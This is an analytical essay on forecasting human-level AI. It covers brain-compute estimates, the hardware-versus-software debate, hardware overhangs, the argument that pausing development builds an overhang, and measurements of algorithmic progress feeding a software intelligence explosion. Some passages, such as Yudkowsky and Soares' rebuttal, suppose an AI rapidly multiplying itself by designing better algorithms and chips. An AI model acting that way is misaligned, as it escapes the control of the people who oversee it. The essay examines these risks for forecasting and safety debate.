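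The estimates differ partly in what they assume the computer has to reproduce. A machine that only has to do what people do can leave out details of a neuron's chemistry that don't affect the result, but nobody knows exactly which details those are. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) says the question of how much computation a brain does "has no canonical answer". At one doubling every eighteen months, each extra factor of ten takes about five years, so the roadmap's range alone covers 75 years.

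It is also unclear whether an AI would need more or less computing power than a brain. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, raises Carlsmith's figure about thirtyfold because it treats the brain as highly efficient. Yudkowsky argued the opposite in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a partly invented dialogue with earlier forecasters. Neurons are slow and noisy, and the brain has to do an enormous amount in parallel because it has time for only about a hundred steps in a row. A fast processor could do some of the same work with far fewer total operations.

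### How much program is in the brain

Yudkowsky had expected software to be the limiting factor since at least 2001, and that April he tried to estimate how much of it the brain contains. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Human-level software crossover date*, used the genome as the brain's source code. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the chemical "letters" of DNA. There are four possible letters, so each one carries two bits, and the whole genome comes to 750 megabytes. He assumed that 2 per cent of it is useful and that 30 per cent of the useful part specifies the brain:

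3 billion × 0.02 × 0.3 = 18 million base pairs, or roughly 20 million

20 million × 2 bits = 40 million bits = 5 megabytes

Yudkowsky then divided the 5 megabytes among the parts of the cerebral cortex. Anatomists had distinguished about 52 areas on each side, or 104 in all. With six "maps" per area and a guess of 40 "modules" per map, that makes about 25,000 modules. Each module gets 800 base pairs, or 200 bytes, about two lines of text. He treated each module as one working part of the program and concluded that a programmer who knew exactly what to do would need about 25,000 such parts, grouped into some 600 larger projects.

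The arithmetic is right, but two of the inputs conflict. Yudkowsky calculated that a map contains about 800 macrocolumns, which are clusters of tens of thousands of neurons, and later put 100 macrocolumns in each module. A map would therefore hold 8 modules, not the 40 he used, and the program would have about 5,000 parts of 1,000 bytes each. The conflict affects only how he divided the program, because its total size of 5 megabytes comes from the genome.

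Yudkowsky did not trust the comparison himself. He wrote that the software an AI needs is "not even vaguely" analogous to the brain's, because their hardware and the ways they develop are so different. He thought general intelligence might need only 15 to 40 separate systems instead of the brain's hundred or so, and that the brain offered little guidance on how much code each would take. The comparison also covered only the cortex. Despite its title, his message does not give a crossover date. Turning 5 megabytes into a date would require an estimate of how fast people can discover what to write, which he did not have.

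Biologists have since revised several of his inputs:

- Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that natural selection preserves about 8.2 per cent of the human genome, four times his useful share. That would raise the total to about 18 megabytes.
- Matthew Glasser and colleagues mapped 180 areas on each side of the cortex in 2016, compared with his 52.
- Frederico Azevedo and colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the brain in 2009, of which only 16 billion were in the cortex and 69 billion were in the cerebellum, which he had ignored.

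The 30 per cent figure is harder to check, because many genes that help to build the brain also have other functions in the body. Still, none of these revisions makes the program enormous. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, a reply to a critic, Kurzweil reached a similar size by another method. He estimated that the genome holds only 23 million bytes of useful information once repetitions are removed, which he noted was less than Microsoft Word.

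A small program can still be hard to find. A few pages of mathematics can take centuries to discover, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain's 5 or 20 megabytes.

### The hardware argument and its critics

Since hardly anyone could date the software, most forecasters assumed that it would follow the hardware fairly soon. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, set out the reasoning, which they found in Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge:

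1. Computing power greater than the brain's will become cheap within several decades.
2. Once it is cheap, people will probably develop human-level software within another two decades.
3. Human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

Sandberg called this the "hardware argument" in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about a talk he and Carl Shulman had given. He found the first premise "pretty plausible" and noted that critics usually attacked the second.

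Moravec had evidence for the second premise from his own field. Robots could follow a white line at 1 MIPS, track patches of grey at 10 MIPS, and follow a road at 100 MIPS. Programs that read printed text improved in the same way, and the newer ones learned letter shapes from examples instead of relying on rules that programmers had written.

He also blamed AI's decades of disappointment on inadequate hardware. Bostrom quotes him as saying that AI researchers were stuck at about 1 MIPS from the 1960s until about 1990 because their budgets shrank as fast as computers got cheaper. They went from $10 million supercomputers to personal computers costing a few thousand dollars. If he was right, the earlier failures were not good evidence that the software was too hard to write, because nobody had tried to write it for an adequate machine.

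In *One Half a Manifesto*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) objected that somebody would have to write the software that starts the process, and that people had shown no sign of being able to. He thought believers avoided this problem by expecting computers to become intelligent and write the software themselves. He added that ordinary software was getting slower and more bloated as processors improved. His laptop ten years earlier had taken an hour to index its files, while his new one, though much faster in every respect, took all night.

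Lanier gave several reasons to doubt that processing power automatically improves programs. Many problems become more than twice as hard when they double in size, so faster hardware does not keep up. Large programs also accumulate old code that nobody dares to change, and they tend to break completely when something small goes wrong. These are good objections, but they are less relevant to an AI that learns from examples, since it can get better without anyone adding more hand-written rules.

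Kurzweil replied on the website Edge that hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled every six years, compared with every year for hardware. Over thirty years, that would make programmers 32 times as productive, while hardware improved a billionfold. He expected copying the brain's methods to make up the difference, so his estimate of when the software would be ready still depended on neuroscience.

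Chalmers took the possibility of superintelligence seriously, but he agreed with the critics on this point. In 2010 he called software the biggest bottleneck and wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so he thought hardware trends were a poor guide. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades but gave it a better than even chance before 2100. He also cited the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who doubted both the use of hardware trends and any forecast measured in decades.

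Vinge had accepted most of this criticism in advance, since he expected the software to arrive only after hardware had far exceeded the brain's computing power. He also knew that the hardware date was uncertain. Vinge recounts that most participants at a workshop in August 1992 agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, and another thought they might be ten billion times too weak.

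Nearly three decades later, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* explained more precisely that the hardware argument leaves out how the computing needed for human-level AI falls as people learn more about building it. The computing available rises in the meantime, and human-level AI becomes possible when it meets the amount needed. Forecasters could plot the amount available but not the amount needed, and the brain's computing power gives at most one point on a graph of a very different process. Yudkowsky compared relying on it to noticing that the brain runs on 20 watts and forecasting human-level AI for the year when computers could have 20 watts of power. He acknowledged in the dialogue that he had made a similar mistake as a teenager, when he called 2020 the most realistic date for a seed AI to take off.

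Comparing computing power to watts goes too far, because more computing power had made programs noticeably better at recognising speech and following a road, while more electricity never had. Estimates of the brain's computing power were therefore a reasonable way to guess roughly when AI research would start to produce impressive results, even if they could not predict when a human-level program would arrive.

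### What the hardware did

The supercomputer forecasts were good. Blue Gene/L passed Bostrom's lower figure in 2005, within his range of dates. In the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, Japan's K computer reached 10¹⁶ operations a second in November 2011, when Kurzweil had expected it. The American machine Summit passed 10¹⁷ in June 2018. In the November 2025 ranking, El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached 1.8 × 10¹⁸.

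Bostrom's estimate of the extra delay for AI researchers was also about right. He had allowed up to ten years beyond 2004 to 2008, or until 2018 at the latest. In 2017 Nvidia released the V100, a single AI chip that could perform more than 10¹⁴ operations a second.

Cheap hardware improved more slowly than Kurzweil expected. Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card went on sale in January 2025 for $999. It can perform about 5.6 × 10¹³ operations a second with 32-bit numbers and just over 10¹⁴ with the less precise 16-bit numbers that AI programs often use. That is close to Moravec's forecast of 10¹⁴ for $1,000 in the 2020s, though the card's price doesn't include the rest of the computer. The card's speed represents a doubling about every 17 months since the 100-MIPS personal computer of 1997.

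| Forecast | Expected | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: 10¹⁴ in a supercomputer | 2004–2008 | 2005 |
| Kurzweil: 10¹⁶ in a supercomputer | early 2010s | 2011 |
| Bostrom: 10¹⁷ in a supercomputer | 2015–2024 | 2018 |
| Moravec: 10¹⁴ for $1,000 | 2020s | early to mid-2020s, at 16-bit precision |
| Kurzweil: 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | about 2020 | not by 2025 |

At 16-bit precision, the RTX 5080 reaches about a hundredth of Kurzweil's figure. Kurzweil counted on specialised chips to bring his date forward, but a graphics card is already a specialised chip, so that shortcut cannot make up the difference.

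AI companies have far more hardware than any of these forecasts required. One Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, which is Carlsmith's estimate for a brain. In 2025 xAI's Colossus data centre had about 200,000 chips at least as powerful as the H100, so it had the computing power of at least 200,000 brains by Carlsmith's estimate and two million by Moravec's. In January 2026 Nvidia presented its Rubin chip, which it rated at 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers, which carry much less information than 16-bit ones.

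Vinge was right that the hardware would be ready before the software. When Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's figure in 2005, nobody had a human-level program to run on it, and still nobody did ten years later. By the time AI programs could hold a conversation or write useful code, the largest computers had passed nearly every estimate not based on a detailed simulation of neurons.

### Written code and learned parameters

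The program that eventually worked is very different from the one Yudkowsky tried to measure. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published llm.c, which can train a small version of GPT-2 with about 1,000 lines of code and no machine-learning library. That is roughly 50 kilobytes, a hundredth of Yudkowsky's 5 megabytes. A company that trains a leading model needs much more code to prepare data and coordinate thousands of chips, but training still produces nearly all of the finished software.

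Almost all the rest is learned parameters, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its examples well. A model with a trillion parameters, such as Kimi K2.6, takes up 500 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter. That is 100,000 times Yudkowsky's estimate for the brain's program and ten million times the size of Karpathy's code. Programmers don't write these numbers and couldn't say what most of them do.

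Some early forecasters distinguished a mind's design from what it learns. In his 2001 reply on Edge, Kurzweil estimated that the data on the brain's connections would be a million times larger than the genome's design for the brain. Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots on large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, then copy the results into each robot. But none of these forecasters included the computing needed for learning in their crossover dates. They compared hardware with the computing needed to run a mind, and either dated the software separately or assumed that it would follow.

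Running a model requires a certain number of operations every second, while training it requires a total. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) likens the two measures to a flow and a stock. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, a common rule of thumb gives two operations per parameter for each token it produces and six for each token it trains on. At 50 tokens a second, and with 10 trillion tokens of training text:

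running: 2 × 10¹¹ × 50 = 10¹³ operations a second

training: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations in total

Running this model takes a tenth of the computing power Moravec estimated for a brain, so a machine that matched his estimate could easily run it. Training it on that machine would take about 1,900 years.

The real figures are similar. *GATE* cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations a second, this would have taken more than 300 years. At the same rate, a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first thirty years, so training GPT-4 used about as much computing as ten people's brains do while they grow up and are educated. Moravec's factory computer, which he mentioned in passing in 1998, would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year at 10¹⁷ a second, surprisingly close to the GPT-4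 figure.

The software crossover therefore depends partly on hardware. A company with ten times as much computing power can train a larger model on more text and get better parameters from almost the same code. Later forecasters, such as Ajeya Cotra, took this into account. Her 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy estimated when someone could afford to train a human-level model, and treated the cost of running it as only one input.

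This makes the hardware argument stronger than its critics thought. Lanier had ridiculed colleagues who expected a neural network to become intelligent once Moore's law had made it large and fast enough. The networks behind today's models did improve greatly as companies made them larger, though none suddenly woke up and rewrote its operating system, as in his example. The main training method was also already available. Backpropagation works out how to adjust each connection to reduce a network's errors. In 1998 Bostrom judged that it "doesn't scale well" beyond a few thousand neurons, but it now trains models with a trillion parameters. In 2012, the year Bostrom had guessed the software would be ready, a network trained by backpropagation on two gaming graphics cards won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and convinced many researchers that the method worked.

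Besides computing power, researchers needed network designs that kept improving as they grew, above all the transformer, which a team at Google introduced in 2017 and which nearly all leading language models still use in some form. Someone who knows the design can write a basic transformer in a few hundred lines of code, but arriving at it took decades of work on neural networks. Researchers also needed fast computers to test designs, because many ideas that look promising in small networks fail in large ones.

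## What follows if the software arrives after the hardware

If the missing ideas take decades to find, chips will keep improving in the meantime. Shulman and Sandberg concluded in 2010 that a later arrival would be more abrupt, because more hardware would already be available to run the software.

### Why more researchers may not help

In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg recounts a discussion that began with the disputed step in the hardware argument, from cheap computing power to human-level software. Much of the discussion concerned evidence that better hardware improves AI. Better hardware had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, and had let researchers use larger data sets. The spread of computers had also drawn more clever people into computer science. But in many fields the link was weak, and better software often brought bigger improvements. Since 1970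 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved on anything like that scale.

Sandberg blamed serial bottlenecks, meaning steps that have to happen one after another. Human-level AI needs new algorithms, and the insights behind them are rare and may not come any faster when more people look for them. Experiments take time to design and run, and researchers often can't plan the next one until they have the results of the last. He thought that 10,000 people working for one year probably could not beat 1,000 people working on the same thing for ten years, although both groups put in 10,000 years of work. The formula for diminishing returns to copies agrees. With λ = 0.6:

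10,000 people for 1 year: 10,000^0.6 × 1 = about 250

1,000 people for 10 years: 1,000^0.6 × 10 = about 630

Yudkowsky's 2013 report on cognitive reinvestment also contrasts depth with numbers. *New report*, an outline of its contents, lists Kasparov's 1999 chess match against "The World", which Kasparov won. Tens of thousands of people discussed each move online and then voted on it. Voting is a poor way to combine ideas, so the match is only weak evidence about scientists, who can build on each other's results.

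### Early and gradual, late and abrupt

Sandberg assumed that an AI's effective intelligence is proportional to the amount of fast hardware its owners can give it, whether they use that hardware to run it faster, run more copies or build a larger mind. If so, how abruptly things change depends on how much hardware is available when the first human-level program runs.

If hardware is the limit, someone will build human-level AI almost as soon as the largest affordable computer can run it. Sandberg pictured that computer as a future counterpart of IBM's Sequoia supercomputer or of Google's servers. The AI would fill the machine, leaving little room for a second copy. Its growth would at first follow Moore's law.

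If software is the limit, hardware passes the level needed for one human-level AI and keeps improving for years, creating a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* notes that the spare computers can be in use for other work, as long as their owners can divert them to AI when the software is ready. Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, expected that such hardware might run the first AIs at speeds far above that of human thought. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) describes AIs copied across so many cheap machines that they quickly outnumber humans.

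The size of an overhang is easy to calculate if hardware per dollar doubles every eighteen months:

copies for the price of one = 2^(delay in years / 1.5)

Here the "price of one" is what a single copy would have cost when hardware first became good enough.

| Software arrives late by | Copies for the price of one | Combined output if λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1 | 1 |
| 3 years | 4 | 2.3 |
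| 6 years | 16 | 5.3 |
| 15 years | about 1,000 | 64 |
| 30 years | about 1,000,000 | about 4,100 |

If the software arrives as soon as the hardware can run it, people start with one very expensive AI, then have two, then four, and have fifteen years to adjust before they can afford 1,000. If it arrives fifteen years late, they go from none to 1,000 at once. Sandberg thought this dangerous because most societies would be unprepared, there would be little time to make the AIs safe, and whoever got there first would gain so much that others would be tempted to cut corners.

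### Yudkowsky's three cases

Yudkowsky had already considered how much hardware would be available in *The Plan to Singularity*. Yudkowsky imagined a seed AI called Elisson that rewrites itself, shows flashes of real creativity and then runs up against the limits of its machine. What its makers did next would depend on the hardware:

1. Enough hardware is already in the institute's basement, so they can go ahead.
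2. They can rent enough for a few days for a couple of million dollars, which they do quietly.
3. Enough hardware doesn't exist. They try the best available machine, fail, and go on with their research until a much better supercomputer comes out.

The first case is a large overhang. If a $20,000 machine could run the AI, $2 million would buy a hundred of them. In the third case there is no overhang. Yudkowsky worried at the time about having too little hardware, and his plan included encouraging programs that needed enormous computing power so that chip makers would have a reason to keep improving their products.

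In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky worried more about having too much computing power than too little. He pictured the intelligence a researcher needs to build an AI as a slowly falling line, with the best projects as peaks below it, whereas most people pictured computing power as a curve rising to cross a fixed line, the power of the brain. In his picture, AI arrives when the falling line touches the highest peak. If the line keeps falling, any good programmer might be able to build one. He thought someone might even create an AI by accident, given a computer a thousand times as powerful as a brain or a global network a million times as powerful.

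Extra hardware would not help in the same way with making the AI "Friendly", his word for one that benefits people and doesn't harm them, because that depends on understanding. It might even make the task harder. With enough computing power, developers could evolve an AI by trial and error as easily as design one, and he thought an evolved AI would be harder to make Friendly. Extra hardware would also speed up the AI's rise once it began. He concluded that it would be best to build a Friendly AI soon after computers first made one possible.

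This is a good argument for not letting software fall behind hardware only if someone knows how to make an AI Friendly by then. Yudkowsky expected the work on Friendliness to take less than a tenth of the total programming effort.

### Whether a late transition could be smooth

Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a transition that was both late and smooth, but many people expect one. The AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote in a 2018 essay that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world sooner, because weaker systems matter before superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky (2021) objected that people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect the large effects to be further in the future.

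Their view could be right if hardware stops improving. *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?* considers the possibility that physics prevents computers from becoming much better than the supercomputers of about 2020, which might leave a self-improving AI unaffordable for generations. If hardware stalled at four times the amount needed, four copies would be affordable whether the software was three years late or fifty. Computers have kept improving since 2020, so this has not happened yet.

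A late transition could also be smooth if the software came in many small steps. Each partial success would put more of the hardware to use and give people some warning. Sandberg's late case is abrupt because it assumes a long period of disappointing programs, followed by a final insight that makes everything work.

Alternatively, extra hardware might add little intelligence. A graph from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) shows chess ratings rising almost linearly over more than thirty years while computing power grew exponentially. According to *Summary*, an outline of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, he infers from fifty years of such diminishing returns that AI has been getting harder to improve. However, a thousand copies can do a lot of work even if none is cleverer than the first. In the formula, λ would have to be as low as 0.1 for a thousand copies to do the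 work of only two.

However, if the software is late because extra human researchers can't speed up the insights it needs, extra AI researchers may not be able to speed up the next insights either. A thousand copies of an AI would be in much the same position as Sandberg's 10,000 people. Faster thinking would help more than extra copies because it shortens every step that must be done in sequence. But today's chips are much better at running many copies in parallel than at running one copy faster, and experiments would still take time. A late arrival could therefore bring a sudden jump in how much work AIs do, followed by slow progress in how well they think. The case for this jump is stronger than the case for an intelligence explosion straight after it.

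### The overhang from training

AI companies today need hardware to train their software, so suitable hardware can't pile up for decades before the software arrives. This rules out the largest overhangs in the table, unless researchers find a way to train with far less computing. But training a model takes so much more computing than running it that a different overhang appears whenever a company finishes one.

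At six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each token produced, the computing that trains a model on 10 trillion tokens can produce three times as many:

(6 × 10 trillion) / 2 = 30 trillion tokens

The number of parameters cancels out, so the result is the same for a large model or a small one. Suppose that a person produces 100 tokens a minute, or about 75 words, for 2,000 hours a year:

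100 × 60 × 2,000 = 12 million tokens a year

30 trillion / 12 million = 2.5 million years of human work

This assumes that the model can do the work, that it needs no more tokens than a person, that reading takes no compute, and that chips are as efficient at running a model as at training one. For 2026 models, the assumption about tokens is the most misleading.

People think much more than they write, and AI models likewise use many more tokens for reasoning than for their final answers. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, for the research group Epoch AI, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimate that people think at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. They also found that OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on each software task that takes a person an hour. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*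 (2026) allows 57.6 million output tokens for each AI worker's 160-hour month, or 360,000 an hour.

| Basis | Tokens per hour of human work | Years of human work from 30 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens a minute | 6,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Speed of human thought | 30,000 | 500,000 |
| GPT-5, low end | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* | 360,000 | 42,000 |
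| GPT-5, high end | 1,000,000 | 15,000 |

Speeds measured in autumn 2026 allow a rough check. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 write 67 to 94 tokens a second, or about 240,000 to 340,000 an hour. If such a model took as long as a skilled person to do a task, 30 trillion tokens would equal 44,000 to 62,000 years of that person's work. The figure would be higher for tasks the model finishes faster than the person.

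Two other corrections nearly cancel each other. Chips usually achieve a smaller share of their rated speed when they run a model than when they train one. If they achieved 10 per cent when running and 40 per cent when training, the result would fall to a quarter. But companies now train on much more than 10 trillion tokens. Alibaba used about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025, which multiplies the result by 3.6.

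An estimate of 40,000 years of work is therefore more reasonable than 2.5 million, though it could easily be several times too high or too low. If training took three months and the company then ran the finished model on the same chips for three months, the model would still do as much work in that time as 160,000 full-time employees. Denain and colleagues estimated that all the leading AI companies together had about 10,000 employees.

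The number of copies would then grow even without a bigger budget. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. If that continued, the money that paid for 160,000 digital workers would pay for about 2 million of the same ability a year later. In Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects hundreds of millions of human-level AIs to automate AI research and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

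### Whether the spare hardware is already in use

Some readers of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, including AI Impacts co-founder Katja Grace in 2014, doubted that developers would leave cheap, useful hardware unused until their AI reached human level. An overhang therefore requires a reason the hardware was not worth using when the program was slightly worse. A small project might suddenly attract money for hardware after a breakthrough, but a rich company or a government would already have spent it. Grace also pointed out that using up an overhang gives a one-off gain, after which growth depends again on new chips and better software.

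AI companies in 2026 don't have much idle hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports in November that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In PC Gamer's *The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated says Google AI Studio lead*, Logan Kilpatrick of Google guesses that the gap between supply and demand is growing by a single-digit percentage every day. The article also cites a leaked Google slide that called for computing capacity to double every six months. At that rate, the ten doublings needed to run 1,000 copies in the earlier example would take five years instead of fifteen.

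A company that wants to run more copies of a model must take chips from something else. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips and used about 44 per cent of them to run models. Moving the rest from training and experiments to running models would multiply the number of copies by only 2.3.

Many copies were already running, though. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers on tasks its models could do, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* gives a similar figure, 6.8 million, for the whole world in early 2026, partly because it allows each worker more tokens. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by Carlsmith's estimate for the brain gives only about 100,000. Forecasters who used brain estimates to predict the number of copies may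 therefore have been far too low, at least for the kinds of work that models do well.

These figures support Grace's objection, but a commenter on the AI Impacts blog noted that a single training run could take the world from no access to a capability to many copies for anyone who has the parameters. Nobody can run the new model until training ends, and soon afterwards its owner may be able to run millions of copies. How much this matters depends on the gap between the new model and the old one. Replacing 7 million old copies with 7 million slightly better ones changes little, but if the new model is the first that can do AI research without human help, the company gains an enormous research staff as soon as it switches over.

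### Whether a pause would build an overhang

Shulman and Sandberg's argument made delay look risky. If software was the limiting factor, Sandberg saw some sense in solving the software problems early, though he thought this would be very hard, or in slowing Moore's law, though he doubted anyone would want to. He also suggested working on brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into a computer, hoping it would be ready while hardware was still scarce. But if neuroscience delayed emulation, a hardware overhang would develop there too.

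The same reasoning later became an argument against pausing AI development. If governments stopped companies from training stronger models for three years, chip makers could still improve their hardware. If computing per dollar doubled every eighteen months, a dollar would buy four times as much computing when the pause ended. If companies' budgets also quadrupled every year, as Anthropic's spending has, they could use 256 times as much. They could then skip several generations of models that they would otherwise have built and studied one at a time. Yudkowsky had made a related point in 2001, when he expected a ban to slow AI much more than computing, so that AI would come within reach of uncooperative countries, then smaller groups and finally a lone hacker.

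Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the overhang in 2023 as a reason to move quickly. By then Yudkowsky no longer thought that anyone was close to making an advanced AI safe. He and Soares reject Altman's argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They argue that using all the hardware as it becomes available would not keep progress gradual. Human intelligence evolved gradually, but still too fast for other animals to adapt. An AI that needed much of the world's computing power might soon find algorithms and chip designs that allowed a thousand more like it. A data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much power as a large light bulb, so AI may be able to become much more efficient.

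If they are right, an early transition could also be abrupt, contrary to Shulman and Sandberg. Yudkowsky and Soares add that hardware is freed up anyway when training ends, and that developers would not learn how to make AIs safe from a quick succession of stronger ones. They also note that Altman went on to build far more computing hardware, which is hard to reconcile with wanting a smaller overhang. That is a fair criticism of Altman, but his argument could be correct even if he didn't act on it.

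Pulse Augur's *AI safety researchers debate hardware overhang risk from paused development* summarises an AI Impacts analysis that looked for similar overhangs in other technologies and found no clear example. One reader replied on the AI Impacts blog that most technologies depend on research into the technology itself, so a pause delays all progress. AI may depend more on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

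The size of the overhang would depend mostly on who kept buying chips. Companies that could not train new models would need fewer, although customers would still pay to use the existing ones. Budgets would probably not quadruple every year, so an increase close to fourfold is more likely than 256-fold. Governments could reduce the overhang further by limiting chip production as well as training.

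Even with a large overhang, companies would have no more hardware at the end of the three-year pause than they would have had without it. They would lose the chance to learn from the models they would have built during the pause, but safety researchers would gain three years to study existing models. That time would be much less useful if most safety problems show up only in stronger models.

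## Whether better software alone can carry AI to superintelligence

A company that can't buy more chips can still improve the software on the ones it has. If AIs do most of that work, every improvement gives the company more or better AI researchers for the next one. A software intelligence explosion is AI progress that accelerates in this way while hardware stays fixed. Yudkowsky's 1998 model allowed for one, but he had no measurements of how fast AI software was improving or how quickly the improvements were getting harder to find. Researchers have since estimated both, but their estimates differ a good deal.

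### Measuring progress in algorithms

AI models have improved partly because companies used more computing to train them and partly because researchers found better algorithms. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, researchers choose a level of performance and compare how much computing old and new methods need to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) did this for AlexNet, the network that won a 2012 image-recognition contest, and found that by 2019 a newer network could match it with 1/44 of the computing. According to the paper, this may greatly understate the progress, because the comparison starts only when someone first reaches the chosen level, and older methods might have needed an astronomical amount of computing to get there.

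Anson Ho and colleagues applied a statistical version of the method to 231 language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They credited algorithms with any improvement that growth in model size and training data could not explain. They estimated that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months, and that the total gain between 2012 and 2023 was about 22,000-fold. Economists estimate technological progress in much the same way, as the growth left over after they have counted workers and machines, so their estimates also include the effects of anything they failed to count.

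In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced the components of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more computing the model then needed to reach the same score. Most of the newer components made less than a twofold difference. An LSTM, a type of network that language researchers used before the transformer, needed 7.9 times as much computing. Even after allowing for innovations they had not tested, the researchers could account for less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency at this scale.

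Most of the missing gain seems to depend on size. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing to reach an easy target, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated an advantage of about 77-fold at the amounts of computing used in 2017 and 352-fold at those used in 2023, even without the transformer's later refinements. Much of the "algorithmic" progress after 2017 may therefore have come from companies training larger models, which increased the advantage of an existing algorithm. The researchers attribute 88 per cent of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against training data.

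The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so applying the results to 2023 requires a long extrapolation. Ho and colleagues had also looked for algorithms whose advantage grows with scale and judged the effect negligible. The experiments are still the better evidence because they change one thing at a time, while published models differ in many ways.

With fixed hardware, the gains from training ever larger models would stop. A new idea as good as the transformer would still bring a large gain, but its advantage would not keep growing. Past rates of software progress therefore probably overstate what software can do alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only until they outgrow the available computing power. The paper also suggests another explanation for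 the evidence: researchers found algorithms suited to larger machines because they were getting larger machines. If hardware stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for other kinds of algorithms.

### What a fall in price measures

Epoch AI reported a thirteenfold yearly fall in cost, while Ho and colleagues measured algorithmic progress of a little under threefold a year. Software may not explain all of the difference, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or when a seller accepts a smaller profit to win customers from a rival.

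*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to isolate software's contribution by tracking the price of a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, among models whose parameters anyone can download. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the result as a 3.2-fold fall a year after subtracting improvements in hardware, with a 90 per cent range of 1.5 to 6.8. That is 1.7 halvings, compared with 3.7 for Epoch AI's thirteenfold fall, so software would account for a little under half of Epoch AI's figure. This comparison is rough because the two estimates use different models and periods.

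The rate also depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year for one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold for another. A fall in the price of reaching a given score doesn't mean the best models are improving at the same rate. A small model may match last year's best model on one test but do much worse at other work.

Still, prices are relevant to a software intelligence explosion, because the cost of running a model determines how many AI researchers can run on a fixed number of chips. Tadepalli therefore treats the efficiency of running models as the main quantity to measure. Because the price data cover few models and a short period, the paper pools them with three estimates of training efficiency, which lowers the estimated yearly efficiency gain from 3.2-fold to about 2.5-fold.

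### The feedback equation

Economists already had an equation for research in which each discovery makes the next one harder. Applied to AI software, it is:

growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

S is the level of the software, measured by how much it can do with a given amount of computing. R is research effort, c is a constant and λ is the parallelisation exponent. The new quantity, β, measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a fourfold improvement in software halves the growth rate that the same research effort produces. Hanson's objection to a sharp rise was, in effect, that β is large.

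When people do the research, R depends on how many of them a company hires. When AIs do it on fixed hardware, R grows with S, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting S in place of R gives:

growth rate of S = c × S^(λ − β)

Researchers usually compare λ and β with the ratio r = λ/β. Growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

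Suppose the first doubling takes 8 months and β is 0.5. If λ is 0.6, each later doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before. If λ is 0.4, each takes about 7 per cent more.

| λ | r | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 15 months | 111 months |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 8 months | 80 months |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 4.3 months | 60 months |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 11 days | 26 months |

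Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. With r at 1.2, this takes five years instead of nearly seven at a steady pace, which is faster but hardly an explosion. If the equation held forever, S would become infinite after ten years. But software must have some limit, and r would have to fall as AIs approached it.

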